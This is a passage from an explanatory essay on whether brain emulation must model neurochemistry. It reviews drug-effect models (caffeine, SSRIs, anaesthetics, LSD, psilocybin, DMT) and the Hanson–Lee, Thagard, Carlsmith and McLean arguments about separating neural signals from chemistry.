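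|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 38% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 67% | 53% |

Ten hours after the coffee, adenosine occupies slightly more receptors than it did just before it, even though a quarter of the caffeine remains. If the modeller had represented the coffee as a permanent change in one constant and kept the adenosine level fixed, the simulated person would be as alert at bedtime as at noon.

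A simulation can set the caffeine level from a fixed timetable, because the liver clears the drug at a rate that hardly depends on what the brain is doing. The adenosine level would have to be calculated from the simulated person's own sleeping and waking, because adenosine builds up while a person is awake and caffeine extends that time by delaying sleep.

People who drink coffee every day also become less sensitive to it. In 1993, John Daly's laboratory reported that mice on long-term caffeine had 20% more A1 receptors in the cortex. If adenosine's effect is proportional to the number of receptors it occupies, 20% more receptors would raise the effect in the example above from 0.20 to 0.24 during the caffeine dose and from 0.50 to 0.60 without it. The additional receptors therefore offset little of caffeine's effect, but they leave an unusually strong adenosine signal when the coffee stops,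 which fits the sleepiness of caffeine withdrawal.

The mice also had altered numbers of receptors for serotonin, acetylcholine and other transmitters, so adenosine receptors alone probably don't account for tolerance. A model of a habitual coffee drinker who quits needs at least one variable for receptor numbers that changes over days. Someone who keeps drinking the same amount is easier to simulate, because the receptor numbers have settled and can be treated as constants.

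### Why antidepressants are harder

The most common antidepressants, SSRIs, block the transporter that carries serotonin back into neurons. They start doing this within hours of the first dose, and at ordinary doses they occupy about 80% of the transporters. Patients usually need several weeks to get the full benefit, although trials show some improvement within the first two. A simulation that only lowered the rate of serotonin uptake would produce the whole effect on the first day.

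One explanation for the delay involves receptors through which serotonin neurons detect their own transmitter. When serotonin rises, these autoreceptors make the neurons fire less, which limits the rise. In rodents, the autoreceptors become less sensitive during two or three weeks of treatment and the firing recovers. A toy model needs only two equations:

*R* = 2 / (1 + *qS*),  *S* = *R*/*u*

*R* is the neurons' firing rate, *S* the serotonin level, *u* the rate of uptake and *q* the autoreceptors' sensitivity. All four equal 1 before treatment. The drug immediately cuts *u* to 0.2. Let *q* then fall gradually towards 0.2 with a time constant of a week.

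| Time on the drug | Autoreceptor sensitivity | Firing rate | Serotonin level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First hours | 1 | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| 1 week | 0.49 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 4 weeks | 0.21 | 0.98 | 4.9 |

With *q* fixed, the model would stay at the values in the second row. The toy model shows how a quick block can have a slow effect, but it uses a single serotonin level for the whole brain and assumes that only the transporters clear it. It doesn't explain depression, and nobody has shown that mood simply follows the serotonin level.

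Another explanation for the delay is that mood improves only as the patient has new experiences and interprets them less bleakly. Catherine Harmer's group at Oxford found that antidepressants can shift how people read emotional information, such as facial expressions, within hours or days. If so, a model could hold the drug's chemical effects constant after the first few days, but the simulated patient would have to spend several weeks among other people, and learn from the experience, before feeling better.

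### Anaesthetics as changed synapses

The general anaesthetic propofol prolongs the action of GABA, while ketamine blocks the NMDA receptor for glutamate. In 2025, Sacha and colleagues simulated both drugs with a mean-field model of the whole human brain, which uses a few equations to describe the average activity of each region's excitatory and inhibitory neurons. A human connectome links the regions. The model does not track individual neurons, although *Deep Learning Methods in Neuroscience* (2026) credits it with single-cell resolution. It represents the cellular level only through a set of adjustable constants, which *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) lists.

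| Simulated state | Adaptation of excitatory neurons | Decay time of inhibition | Decay time of excitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 5 picoamperes | 5 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Propofol-like | 30 picoamperes | 7 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Ketamine-like | 30 picoamperes | 5 milliseconds | 3.75 milliseconds |

If a synapse's effect decays exponentially from a fixed peak, its total size is proportional to the decay time. The propofol setting therefore makes each inhibitory signal 40% larger, and the ketamine setting makes each excitatory signal 25% smaller. Both settings also increase adaptation, the tendency of neurons to slow down as they keep firing, sixfold, so *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* cautions against attributing the results to the synaptic changes alone. Noradrenaline and some other neuromodulators reduce adaptation, so the larger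 value could represent the loss of the brain's arousal signals under anaesthesia.

Sacha and colleagues first compared the model with brain scans. In the scans, brain activity followed the anatomical connections more closely under propofol and in deep sleep than in waking, but not under ketamine. The simulations showed the same differences between states, although they exaggerated the increase.

They also gave the simulated brain a brief pulse and calculated the perturbational complexity index, which measures how far the response spreads and how varied its pattern is. The index was higher with the waking settings than with either drug or in simulated sleep. This agrees with measurements on people for propofol, but probably not for ketamine. In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues found that the index stayed near its waking level in volunteers under ketamine anaesthesia, who afterwards reported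 vivid dreams.

*A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* (2026) treats two properties as marks of anaesthesia: a weaker response to stimulation, and activity that follows the anatomy more closely. The real ketamine data appear to lack both, so the match with propofol is better evidence for the model. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) reviews similar simulations of the mouse brain, which also reproduced differences in the depth of anaesthesia. The simulated slow waves became slower as anaesthesia deepened, as they do in recordings from mice.

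A constant may not be enough to simulate a dose of anaesthetic, though. In 2010, Max Kelz's laboratory found that mice and flies stopped responding at a higher concentration than the one at which they later recovered. Between those concentrations, whether an animal was awake depended on whether it had been awake before. A modeller who enters such a dose as a constant also has to start the model in the right state.

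### LSD and the map of serotonin receptors

LSD lasts long enough for modellers to treat a dose as constant during a scan. In *Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps Explains Non-linear Functional Effects*, Deco, Cruzat and colleagues (2018) set out to simulate an experiment in which 15 people received 75 micrograms of LSD into a vein on one day and a placebo on another. The drug's effects stayed near their peak for about four hours, and each scan took only seven minutes.

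The model divides the brain into 90 regions, connected according to scans of 16 other people. Deco and colleagues assumed that LSD raises the gain of excitatory neurons in proportion to the local density of 5-HT2A receptors:

gain in region *i* = normal gain × (1 + *s* × *d*(*i*))

Here *d*(*i*) is the receptor density in region *i*, from an atlas based on scans of 210 people, and *s* is a single number for the whole brain. If the densities are scaled so that the highest is 1, *s* = 0.2 raises gain by 20% in the region with the highest density and by 10% in a region with half that density.

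To compare the model with real scans, Deco and colleagues divided each scan into overlapping one-minute windows. They calculated which regions' activity rose and fell together in each window, then how similar each window's pattern was to every other's. The model had to reproduce the distribution of these similarities. They first set *s* to zero and adjusted the strength of the connections between regions to fit the placebo scans. They then kept that strength and varied only *s* to fit the LSD scans, which the model matched best when *s* was about 0.2.

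Deco and colleagues chose *s* to match the LSD scans, so a good match at that value is not a prediction. Replacing the receptor map gives better evidence. When they randomly reassigned the 90 densities among the regions 200 times, the fit got significantly worse. Maps of three other serotonin receptors and of the serotonin transporter also did worse than the 5-HT2A map, and a uniform density did worse than any real receptor map. A value of *s* fitted on a random half of the participants worked about equally well on the other half.

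These controls have weaknesses. Deco and colleagues tested the shuffled maps at the value of *s* that suited the real map, so a shuffled map might have done better at a different value. Shuffling also destroys the natural similarity between neighbouring regions, which makes the shuffled maps easier to beat. The other serotonin maps are a fairer comparison because they keep that similarity, and the 5-HT2A map beat them by less. *From neurotransmitters to networks*, a review, points out that the 5-HT1A map did nearly as well as the 5-HT2A map. LSD acts on both receptors, so a model with both might be more accurate, but the close result also means that these scans do not single out one receptor as clearly as the ketanserin trial does.

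A receptor map does not directly show where a drug will have the most effect. Herzog, Mediano and colleagues (2023), in *A whole-brain model of the neural entropy increase elicited by psychedelic drugs*, used the same kind of model to calculate the entropy of each region's firing rate, a measure of how varied it was. Turning on the receptor effect raised average entropy from 2.15 to 2.25, about 5%, and entropy rose in every region. Experiments had already found such a rise under psychedelics, but nobody had fitted the model to those results.

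Across the whole brain, receptor density explained only about 0.5% of the variation between regions in how much entropy rose, while the total strength of a region's connections explained 45%. Density was a good predictor only in a group of 11 regions that Herzog and colleagues identified during the analysis. When they kept the receptor map but rewired the connections at random, the pattern of increases disappeared. The same local change in gain can therefore have a small or large effect depending on the region's connections, so a modeller needs both the chemistry and the wiring to predict what a drug does.

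### Psilocybin, DMT and chemical levels that change

In the LSD model, serotonin receptors alter the neurons, but the neurons do not affect serotonin. Kringelbach and colleagues added that effect in *Dynamic coupling of whole-brain neuronal and neurotransmitter systems* (2020). In their model, firing in the raphe nuclei, the brainstem's main source of serotonin, releases serotonin, and transporters remove it. The serotonin then alters activity in each region according to its density of 5-HT2A receptors. The model is one of the few coupled simulations of the whole human brain.

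Kringelbach and colleagues fitted the strength of this coupling to scans of nine people who had taken psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms. The model had to match how often the brain was in each of a few recurring patterns of activity and how it moved between them. When the researchers ran the neurons and the serotonin system independently, the model no longer reproduced the effect of psilocybin, as Betuel explains in *Neuroscientists uncover how magic mushrooms "rebalance" the brain*. It also failed to reproduce the effect when they replaced 5-HT2A with other serotonin receptors.

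Kringelbach and colleagues conclude that mutual coupling is essential for understanding the flexibility of the human brain, a broad claim to base on nine people and one drug. Separating the neurons from the serotonin system also stops serotonin from affecting them at all, so the separated model may fail only because serotonin has to act on the neurons somehow. A decisive test would compare the coupled model with two others in which serotonin still acts on the neurons. In one, serotonin would stay at its average level, and in the other it would follow a recording from an earlier run. If the coupled model fits new scans better than both, the feedback from neurons to serotonin contributes to the fit.

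DMT is a psychedelic that wears off within about half an hour, so it is a good test of whether a model has to include a drug's changing level. *Transient destabilization of whole brain dynamics induced by N,N-Dimethyltryptamine (DMT)* (Piccinini, Sanz Perl and colleagues, 2025) modelled the brain activity of 15 people who lay in a scanner for 28 minutes and were injected with 20 milligrams of the drug eight minutes in. Each brain region is represented by an abstract oscillator. Its oscillations continue if a number called *a* is above zero, and die away and leave only noise if *a* is below zero. Before the injection, *a* is 0.07. Afterwards, it follows a curve shaped like the drug's level in the blood, changing rapidly and then returning slowly, which makes this a scheduled simulation.

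Piccinini and colleagues fitted the size and timing of the curve. In the best fit for DMT, *a* moved quickly towards zero, with the greatest change about five minutes after the injection. For the placebo, *a* hardly moved. They then tried a simpler model, in which *a* changed to a new constant after the injection. This model fitted the placebo data better than the curve did, as one would expect, and fitted the DMT data no worse, to within statistical error.

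The level of DMT in the brain changed during those 20 minutes, and the participants could feel it. But the scans, averaged over the group and analysed in this way, could not distinguish a drug effect that changed over time from a constant one. So a match between a fixed simulation and scan data is weak evidence that the chemistry was steady.

The DMT model also predicted that the brain would respond most strongly to a rhythmic signal about four minutes after the dose. In the simulation, the increase over placebo was larger in networks with more 5-HT2A receptors (a correlation of about 0.9, but across only six networks). No one had yet tried this kind of stimulation on people taking psychedelics. Piccinini and colleagues cite a magnetic-pulse experiment that found no change in the cortex's responsiveness under psilocybin, a result that agrees only partly with their prediction.

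### Atlases of other receptors

Most drugs act on receptors besides 5-HT2A, and modellers now have maps of many of them. Hansen, Shafiei and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping neurotransmitter systems to the structural and functional organization*, combined data from many research groups into an atlas of the human cortex. According to *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke*, the atlas covers 19 receptors from nine transmitter systems, in more than 1,200 healthy people. Ceballos, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of neuropeptide systems in the human brain*, added maps of 38 neuropeptide receptors. These maps are less direct because they show where the receptors' genes are active, which is only a rough guide to how many receptors a cell has.

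With such maps, a modeller could combine a drug's effects on several receptors:

gain in region *i* = normal gain × (1 + Σ *c*(*j*) × *f*(*j*) × *d*(*j*,*i*))

The sum runs over receptor types, where *d*(*j*,*i*) is the density of type *j* in region *i*, from the atlas, and *f*(*j*) is the drug's occupancy of that type, from the first occupancy equation if no other substance competes. A drug whose concentration equals its binding constant for one receptor but is a tenth of its binding constant for another would occupy 50% of the first and 9% of the second. The coefficients *c*(*j*) set how strongly and in which direction each occupied receptor changes the gain. No atlas contains them, so researchers would have to measure them in tissue or fit them to scans. With 19 receptors and a few dozen participants, many different sets of coefficients would fit the scans well.

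### Matching scans without behaviour

These whole-brain models all reproduce statistics of brain activity, but none reproduces behaviour. The simulated brain on LSD receives no visual input, does not hear the music that the real participants listened to, and cannot answer questions about what it sees or hears. The simulated anaesthetic changes how a pulse spreads between regions, but the model does not simulate a patient who stops following instructions. *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* comes closest to psychology. Its model, fitted to individual participants, captured differences in their brains' responses to LSD that were related to their altered experience. The participants reported that experience themselves, and the model did not generate any.

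The models also differ in what psychedelics do to a neuron. Deco and colleagues raise the gain of excitatory neurons. The psilocybin model in *A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* closes some of the potassium leak channels in both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which brings them closer to firing. This model produced stronger and more complex fluctuations in activity, as in experiments. *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 study with 30 subject-specific models, simulates the drugs by strengthening the excitatory synapses onto one class of deep cortical neurons. The DMT model doesn't specify a cellular action, and the drug moves an oscillator towards a tipping point.

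Each of these can be a reasonable summary at its own level of detail. But just as lobster circuits with very different settings kept the same rhythm, the summaries could agree on a resting scan and still disagree about what the person does during a task, after a second drug or at a higher dose. Testing them on a memory or attention task would require models that can perform the task.

### From drug effects to what a model needs

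Drugs change the mind, which supports representing the effects of chemicals in some form in a simulated mind. But drug experiments usually don't show that chemical levels have to change while the model runs.

A simulation of an undrugged brain doesn't need a variable for the anaesthetic propofol, for example, because that brain contains none. It does need inhibitory synapses with the right strength and duration, since propofol's effects show that behaviour depends on these. But strength and duration can be constants, as they are in the waking version of the model that Sacha and colleagues used.

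Drug experiments mostly show how behaviour responds to a chemical change, not how much the chemical varies in an undrugged brain. The changes they make are often far larger than natural ones. In the caffeine example, coffee cuts adenosine's occupancy by 30 percentage points at once, whereas five hours of waking raises it by 10 points. Even if coffee had a large effect, that would not show how much the smaller, slower change matters.

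When Deco and colleagues applied the LSD model's receptor map to the placebo scans, the fit got worse as *s* increased, so by their measure uniform gain was good enough for a person resting without the drug. Serotonin could still matter in ordinary life. The connection strength they fitted to the placebo scans may already include its average effect, and serotonin probably changes little during seven minutes of lying still. The ketanserin trial doesn't show what the brain's own serotonin was doing at the 5-HT2A receptor either, because no group took ketanserin without LSD.

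Drugs that block one of the brain's own substances can reveal more, especially when they abolish a change in behaviour. In 1978, Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields gave patients a placebo after dental surgery, and some felt less pain. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, increased those patients' pain. Expecting relief had apparently made their brains release opioids. A simulated patient with constant opioid levels wouldn't reproduce this pain relief. Changing the levels on a fixed timetable wouldn't work either, because the timing of the release depends on what the patient believes about the treatment.

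Caffeine relieves the sleepiness of a long day, and in 1997 researchers measured a rise in adenosine in the brains of cats they kept awake. Together these findings suggest that a simulated person who stays up all night needs a variable that builds up with time awake. The variable need not be called adenosine, as long as the modeller can tell where caffeine would act on it.

The size of the change in behaviour also depends on the drug and the dose. People on moderate doses of many drugs can still hold a conversation and do their jobs. The economist Robin Hanson uses this to argue that the brain's signals can be separated from its chemistry. Whether a drug makes someone a different person is a separate question. A modeller who only wanted competent conversation might tolerate chemical errors that would be unacceptable in a model of someone's mood or sleep.

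Drugs could be especially useful for testing a finished model. Researchers could fit a simulated person to drug-free recordings, then multiply *K*(A) by 4 to represent a coffee and change nothing else. If the simulation's reaction times after a sleepless night improved as much as the real person's did, the model would probably have cause and effect right in that part of its chemistry.

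## Whether the brain's signals can be separated from its chemistry

Whole-brain models of drug effects replace most of a region's chemistry with one or two numbers. In early 2011, Robin Hanson and the technology writer Timothy Lee debated on their blogs whether a model could similarly simplify every cell in the brain and still behave like a person. Hanson thinks the brain's signals depend so little on its other physical details that a model can omit those details. Lee thinks nobody can know in advance which details are safe to omit.

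### Hanson's argument

Hanson makes his case in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. It has four steps:

1. Evolution shaped brains to process signals, which means producing the right outputs for given inputs.
2. Every physical signal processor has far more degrees of freedom than its signals use. (Degrees of freedom are the separate quantities that together describe a system's state, such as the position of each atom.) To work reliably, it has to shield its signals from the rest.
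3. The brain's signals therefore involve only a tiny fraction of its degrees of freedom and depend little on the others.
4. A model that reproduces these signals accurately enough, along with the way each part of the brain turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, will do what the brain does.

Computer memory is a simple example of such shielding. Suppose a circuit reads any voltage above 0.6 volts as a 1 and any below 0.4 volts as a 0. If heat lowers a stored 1 from 1 volt to 0.95, the circuit still reads it as a 1 and restores it to 1 volt, so the disturbance has no lasting effect. Spikes have a similar property, because once a neuron's voltage passes the threshold, the spike reaches about the same height however strong the input was. Hanson allows for exceptions, since some ways of processing signals use random noise.

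As evidence, Hanson points out that people function nearly as well after a knock on the head, and can still do most of what most jobs require on moderate doses of drugs. He also cites the 200,000 people who had artificial ears at the time, which perform much of the ear's function without simulating its biology. His standard of success is economic. He claims that emulations will be able to replace people in most of the world economy, and he thinks the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs would be enough for that.

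However, a moderate dose of a drug changes a chemical's effects without abolishing them. Losing most of the brain's dopamine causes Parkinson's disease. Ordinary drug use therefore suggests that a model can get a chemical's level somewhat wrong and still be useful, but not that it can leave out the chemical's effects.

### Lee's objections and Hanson's reply

Hanson was answering an earlier post by Lee, *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*. Lee uses "emulation" more narrowly than Sandberg and Bostrom, to mean copying the mathematical model that engineers designed a machine to follow. The machine's specification determines which details an emulator must reproduce and which it can ignore. The brain evolved without a specification, so modellers have to judge which details matter, and Lee expects them always to leave out something that affects behaviour.

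Emulators of designed machines leave things out too. One of Lee's commenters noted that an emulator can run the software of a 1980s arcade machine without reproducing how the real machine behaves when it overheats. Whether that omission matters depends on what the emulator is for, and whether a model of a person needs to respond to a fever depends on its purpose in the same way. Without a specification for the brain, researchers have to find out by experiment which details matter, which could take a long time but is possible in principle.

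Lee also argues that small errors in modelling each neuron will compound, as they do in weather forecasts. As a simplified example, suppose that each step of a simulation multiplies the existing error by a factor *k* and adds a new error of 1%. If *k* is 0.5, the total error never exceeds 2%, but if *k* is 1.1, it passes 100% after 26 steps. Hanson's shielding argument amounts to claiming that *k* is below 1 for the signals that matter.

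In a simulated brain, the exact sequence of spikes may well diverge quickly from the original's, but other features are probably stable, since people remember their own names for decades. Several commenters pointed out that a weather model can't forecast a particular day months ahead but can still reproduce the climate. A simulated person similarly needs the right habits, skills and memories, rather than the exact thoughts the original would have had. Missing chemistry threatens these lasting characteristics more directly than random errors do. For example, if a model keeps a stress hormone too high, the error may never grow, but it could make the simulated person tense every day.

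In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee objects that artificial ears are a poor precedent. Engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century, so they built a new device to do the ear's job instead of copying a natural ear. Nobody has a comparable description of what the brain's parts do. Cochlear implants do give Hanson some support, because many users can follow speech with at most about two dozen electrodes, although the auditory nerve has some 30,000 fibres. But users usually need months of practice, during which a healthy brain learns to interpret the crude signal. If every part of a simulated brain were equally crude, no healthy part would be left to compensate.

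Hanson replied that modellers need decent signal-processing models of each type of cell but don't otherwise need to understand how the brain works. He said they already have fairly good models of some types and still need them for the rest. He repeated this view in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan.

Hanson's approach still needs a good deal of chemistry. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his book about a world of emulated people, he says the scan must show the brain in fine spatial and chemical detail so that modellers can identify each cell's type. The model of each cell also has an internal state that incoming signals can change. A modeller could use that state to represent a slow effect of dopamine or cortisol.

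### What protein folding shows

Lee also used proteins to argue that knowing a system's parts does not mean a computer can predict what the whole will do. Biologists know the sequence of many proteins and much of the chemistry that makes them fold. But computer scientists believe that predicting how proteins fold is "NP-hard" in general, so the time needed for the hardest cases probably grows extremely fast with their size. Lee thought computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes.

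Hanson dismissed this example because proteins don't fold in order to process signals, but advances in AI have since made it support his side. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. One of Lee's commenters had already pointed out that NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases rather than typical ones. Evolution also tends to favour proteins that fold reliably.

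AlphaFold only partly supports Hanson's approach, however, because it learned to predict shapes from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had already measured, and does not simulate how the parts of the chain push and pull on one another. The closest equivalent for a brain would be a network trained on an enormous record of what a person sensed, said and did. Like the language model trained on a diary, that network would be a simulation rather than an emulation. AlphaFold also predicts a final shape, whereas a simulated mind has to produce a long series of events.

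### Chemicals as signals

Under Hanson's argument, a model can ignore anything that isn't a signal, but many of the brain's chemicals are signals. The philosopher Paul Thagard argues in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002) that these chemicals change what a network of neurons can compute by affecting what happens inside each cell, which cells can affect one another, and when.

Some of these chemical signals travel against the direction of the wiring. A receiving neuron can send nitric oxide back to the neuron that signalled to it, and Thagard notes that this may be important for learning. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has suggested that, because the gas spreads, learning might change groups of neighbouring synapses together rather than one at a time. Brain cells also have receptors for cytokines, the messenger proteins of the immune system. Timescales vary too, from the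 few microseconds an electrical synapse takes to pass a signal to the hours or days over which some neuropeptides act.

Thagard concedes that little direct evidence ties the highest-level thinking, such as problem solving, to particular transmitters or modulators. He argues instead that chemicals affect thinking indirectly, by shaping emotions. One of his main examples is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain damage had cut links between the neocortex and the amygdala, a region important for emotion. They made very poor decisions, although their verbal and mathematical abilities were intact. These cases are good evidence that decisions depend on emotion, but because the damage cut wiring, they don't show that the chemistry of emotion does anything that a model of the wiring would miss.

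Thagard does not conclude that every model of the mind has to include molecules. He compares models to maps. A world map is enough to show that Italy is south of Switzerland, but a hiker in the Alps needs more detail. His position is compatible with most of Hanson's argument. If a change in dopamine signals to neurons that a reward was better than expected, dopamine's level is one of the signals that Hanson's model has to reproduce. Thagard's evidence adds signals to the list, but it doesn't show that the brain fails to shield them from everything else.

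### Thagard's estimate of the brain's speed

Thagard suggests that chemistry could raise the brain's speed to about 10²³ calculations per second. He starts from an estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶. Thagard instead multiplies a billion proteins per cell by 100 billion neurons and gets 10¹⁷. He then multiplies that by a million, his guess at how many neurons a single neuron might influence through hormones.

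The arithmetic is wrong, because a billion times 100 billion is 10²⁰, so his method should give 10²⁶. The larger problem is that he never specifies how often a protein calculates anything. The million is the number of connections a whole neuron has, not a rate for each protein. If each protein changed state ten times a second, roughly the pace of a typical enzyme, the total would be 10²¹.

Energy use provides a rough check, because a computer must spend a minimum amount of energy on each bit it erases. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard calculations per second. By the same reasoning, 10²³ calculations per second would take about 300 watts, and 10²⁶ would take about 300 kilowatts. Carlsmith warns that this limit is not conclusive, because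 the brain's operations need not erase bits as a standard computer's do.

Counting individual proteins also greatly exaggerates what a model has to track. If a cell contains a million copies of the same protein, a single number for their concentration will often be enough. Thagard says that a typical cell has about 10,000 kinds of protein. One number for each kind in each of 86 billion neurons makes about 9 × 10¹⁴ numbers, or about nine per synapse. Updating each number ten times a second, with ten arithmetic operations per update, would take about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The largest supercomputers can already do that, although this estimate ignores where in the cell each protein is.

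Hormones in the blood take even less computation to simulate, because a program doesn't need a separate link from every sender to every receiver. If 1,000 neurons release a hormone that affects a million others, the program would need a billion separate links. With a shared level in the blood, it only has to add up 1,000 contributions and apply the result to a million neurons.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. In his full report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he accepts that neuropeptides and similar signals matter but doubts that they add much computation, because they tend to be slower, less precisely targeted and less frequent than ordinary synaptic signals. He cites an estimate that a neuron has to fire several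 hundred spikes to release one vesicle of neuropeptide.

Carlsmith's background is in philosophy, and he says that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates. One of them, Eve Marder, told him that fast and slow processes interact, and that the usual separation between them partly reflects the limits of experiments and computers. This interaction is a good reason to include slow chemistry in a model, but it does not mean that simulating slow chemistry takes a lot of computation.

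### Whether evolution separated software from hardware

Euan McLean rejects the comparison with software altogether in *Is the mind a program?* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post is about whether a practical simulation of a brain would have the same conscious experience, but much of its argument applies equally to behaviour. McLean argues that the brain has a software level only if some description of it is both simple enough to compute and "causally closed", meaning that the present state at that level is enough to predict its future without information from lower levels. Spikes alone are not causally closed, because glial cells, transmitter levels and much else also affect when neurons fire.

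McLean sees no reason why evolution would have produced such a level. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines, but a brain only has to run one mind. Separation also uses more energy, and chips with a closer fit between program and hardware can be 10,000 times more efficient. Natural selection tends to reuse what already exists, so one molecule can have several jobs. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between glial cells, breaks down into sleep-inducing adenosine and is the raw material for cyclic AMP.

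However, evolution may have favoured a software-like level for other reasons. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, point out that living things survive by controlling themselves and their surroundings, and that large-scale quantities are much easier to control. It is nearly impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water, but easy to warm the whole glass. Organisms that could control themselves through large-scale quantities would have an advantage. The brain also has to keep working as its proteins are replaced. Most last only days or weeks, so memories that depended on particular molecules would soon disappear. These are reasons for the software-like level to be independent of individual molecules, but not of their concentrations.

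Rosas and colleagues also offer a way to test for closure. Let *X* be the full state of a system and *Z* a coarser description of it, such as the spikes alone. If the whole history of *X* predicts the future of *Z* no better than the history of *Z* does, then *Z* is informationally closed:

*P*(future of *Z* | past of *X*) = *P*(future of *Z* | past of *Z*)

By this test, the spikes in the earlier one-neuron model are closed if its modulator depends only on the neuron's own firing, because a complete record of past firing then determines the modulator's level. Storing that level as one number still takes far less memory than storing hours of spikes. If a gland elsewhere in the body supplies the modulator, the spikes are not closed, and the model also needs information about the gland or the modulator.

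One of McLean's commenters, Charlie Steiner, objected that even a laptop cannot have perfect closure, since a loose wire can change what it does. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees but argued that the brain has less of it than people assume. Another commenter found the evidence for each mechanism weak. McLean replied that so many mechanisms might matter that at least one probably does.

That reply is reasonable but incomplete. If 20 mechanisms each had an independent 10% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. But only two would be expected to matter, and a modeller could add two. To show that simulation is impractical, McLean also has to show that the additions would be very resource-intensive, as the commenter Zac Hatfield-Dodds pointed out. McLean answers that each addition requires others. The spread of ATP, for example, depends on temperature, ion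 channels and electric fields. It remains unclear how far this chain continues before the effects become too small to matter.

Seth Herd, who says he has worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, replied that he had considered many such mechanisms and still largely believed that signals between neurons explain the mind. He thinks most of the brain's other complexity keeps those signals flowing, and the rest takes relatively little computation to simulate. If every interaction were essential, he argued, people would lose consciousness in a magnetic field or whenever their electrolytes were out of balance. Patients can talk normally inside the strong magnet of an MRI scanner, which supports his first example. But the electrolyte example fails because low blood sodium can cause a coma, so a model has to include electrolytes at roughly the right levels.

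The neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru go further than McLean. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they hold that the brain's processes, from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms, are so densely coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. They offer this mainly as a theory of consciousness. As a claim about behaviour it looks too strong, because the neural circuits that control lobsters' stomachs keep similar rhythms with very different settings.

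### Modelling cells without understanding circuits

Hanson's plan could also fail in practice, even if the brain does shield its signals. Another LessWrong writer, who supports mapping the human connectome, gives eight examples of why modellers can't expect to get a working brain just by measuring each type of cell and connecting the models. Several involve chemistry.

During breastfeeding, a mother's oxytocin neurons fire together in a burst every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone, which makes milk flow. Gareth Leng's group and others spent decades working out how the neurons do this. Their 2008 model needed the neurons' dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, to release oxytocin and other signalling molecules. The researchers knew what pattern the model should produce, which Hanson's modellers often would not. Someone who knew only what the neurons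 are for could leave out the mechanism and write a rule that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

Measurements of single cells can easily miss slow chemical effects, as taste aversion shows. An animal that falls ill a few hours after eating a new food learns to avoid it, but not if the illness comes within minutes. In 2015, Adaikkan and Rosenblum found two molecular changes in the part of the cortex that handles taste. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, and one ends after about three hours, the other after about eight. An experimenter who tested these neurons for a few minutes would not discover that their response depended on a meal eaten hours earlier.

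The other examples include synapses that join three neurons instead of two, changes in gene activity inside neurons and glial cells, and receptors whose internal signals can have almost any effect over almost any period. The writer also doubts that cells are easier to study than the brain's functional parts. The genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so the writer guesses that the brain has at most a few thousand distinct functional parts, while more than 3,000 types of brain cell are already known.

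These examples challenge Hanson's belief that modellers can find the right simplifications one cell type at a time. When a large model gives wrong results and nobody knows what its circuits are for, it is very hard to tell which missing chemical caused the error. The examples do not show that signals and chemistry are inseparable, since the rule for oxytocin works only because most of the mechanism behind the pulse can be left out.

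### How many signals, and how close a copy

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of success.

| Writer | What a model has to represent | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | How each type of cell turns signals into other signals | Doing most human jobs |
| Lee | Unknown, because the brain has no specification | A functionally equivalent copy of a brain |
| Thagard | Molecules for some questions, but not for others | Explaining how people think and feel |
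| McLean | Everything that noticeably affects the chosen level | The same conscious experience as the original |
| Herd | Signals between neurons, and a rough version of the rest | Something like an average human experience |

Steven Byrnes, another of McLean's commenters, gives an example of how much the standard for a simulation matters. If a building manager sets the heating to 20.1 °C instead of 20 °C, the change slightly alters transmitter release in a tenant's brain, and eventually the tenant has different thoughts and perhaps makes a different decision. Nobody would say the tenant had become someone else. A simulation that diverged from the original in the same way would fail only a test of exact prediction.

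The 9 × 10¹⁴ protein levels in the calculation above are far more than Hanson seems to have in mind, but a brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms. A model that included all those levels would still have only about one number for every 100 billion atoms, which is a tiny fraction, as Hanson claims. The number of levels is less of an obstacle than finding out how they affect one another and the neurons' firing.

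Even Hanson's economic standard requires some chemistry that changes while the simulation runs, because most jobs involve learning from results, and that learning depends partly on dopamine. An employer might not care whether a simulated accountant's cortisol rises before a deadline, but would soon notice if the accountant kept repeating a mistake.

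## Whether the chemicals themselves matter or only their effects

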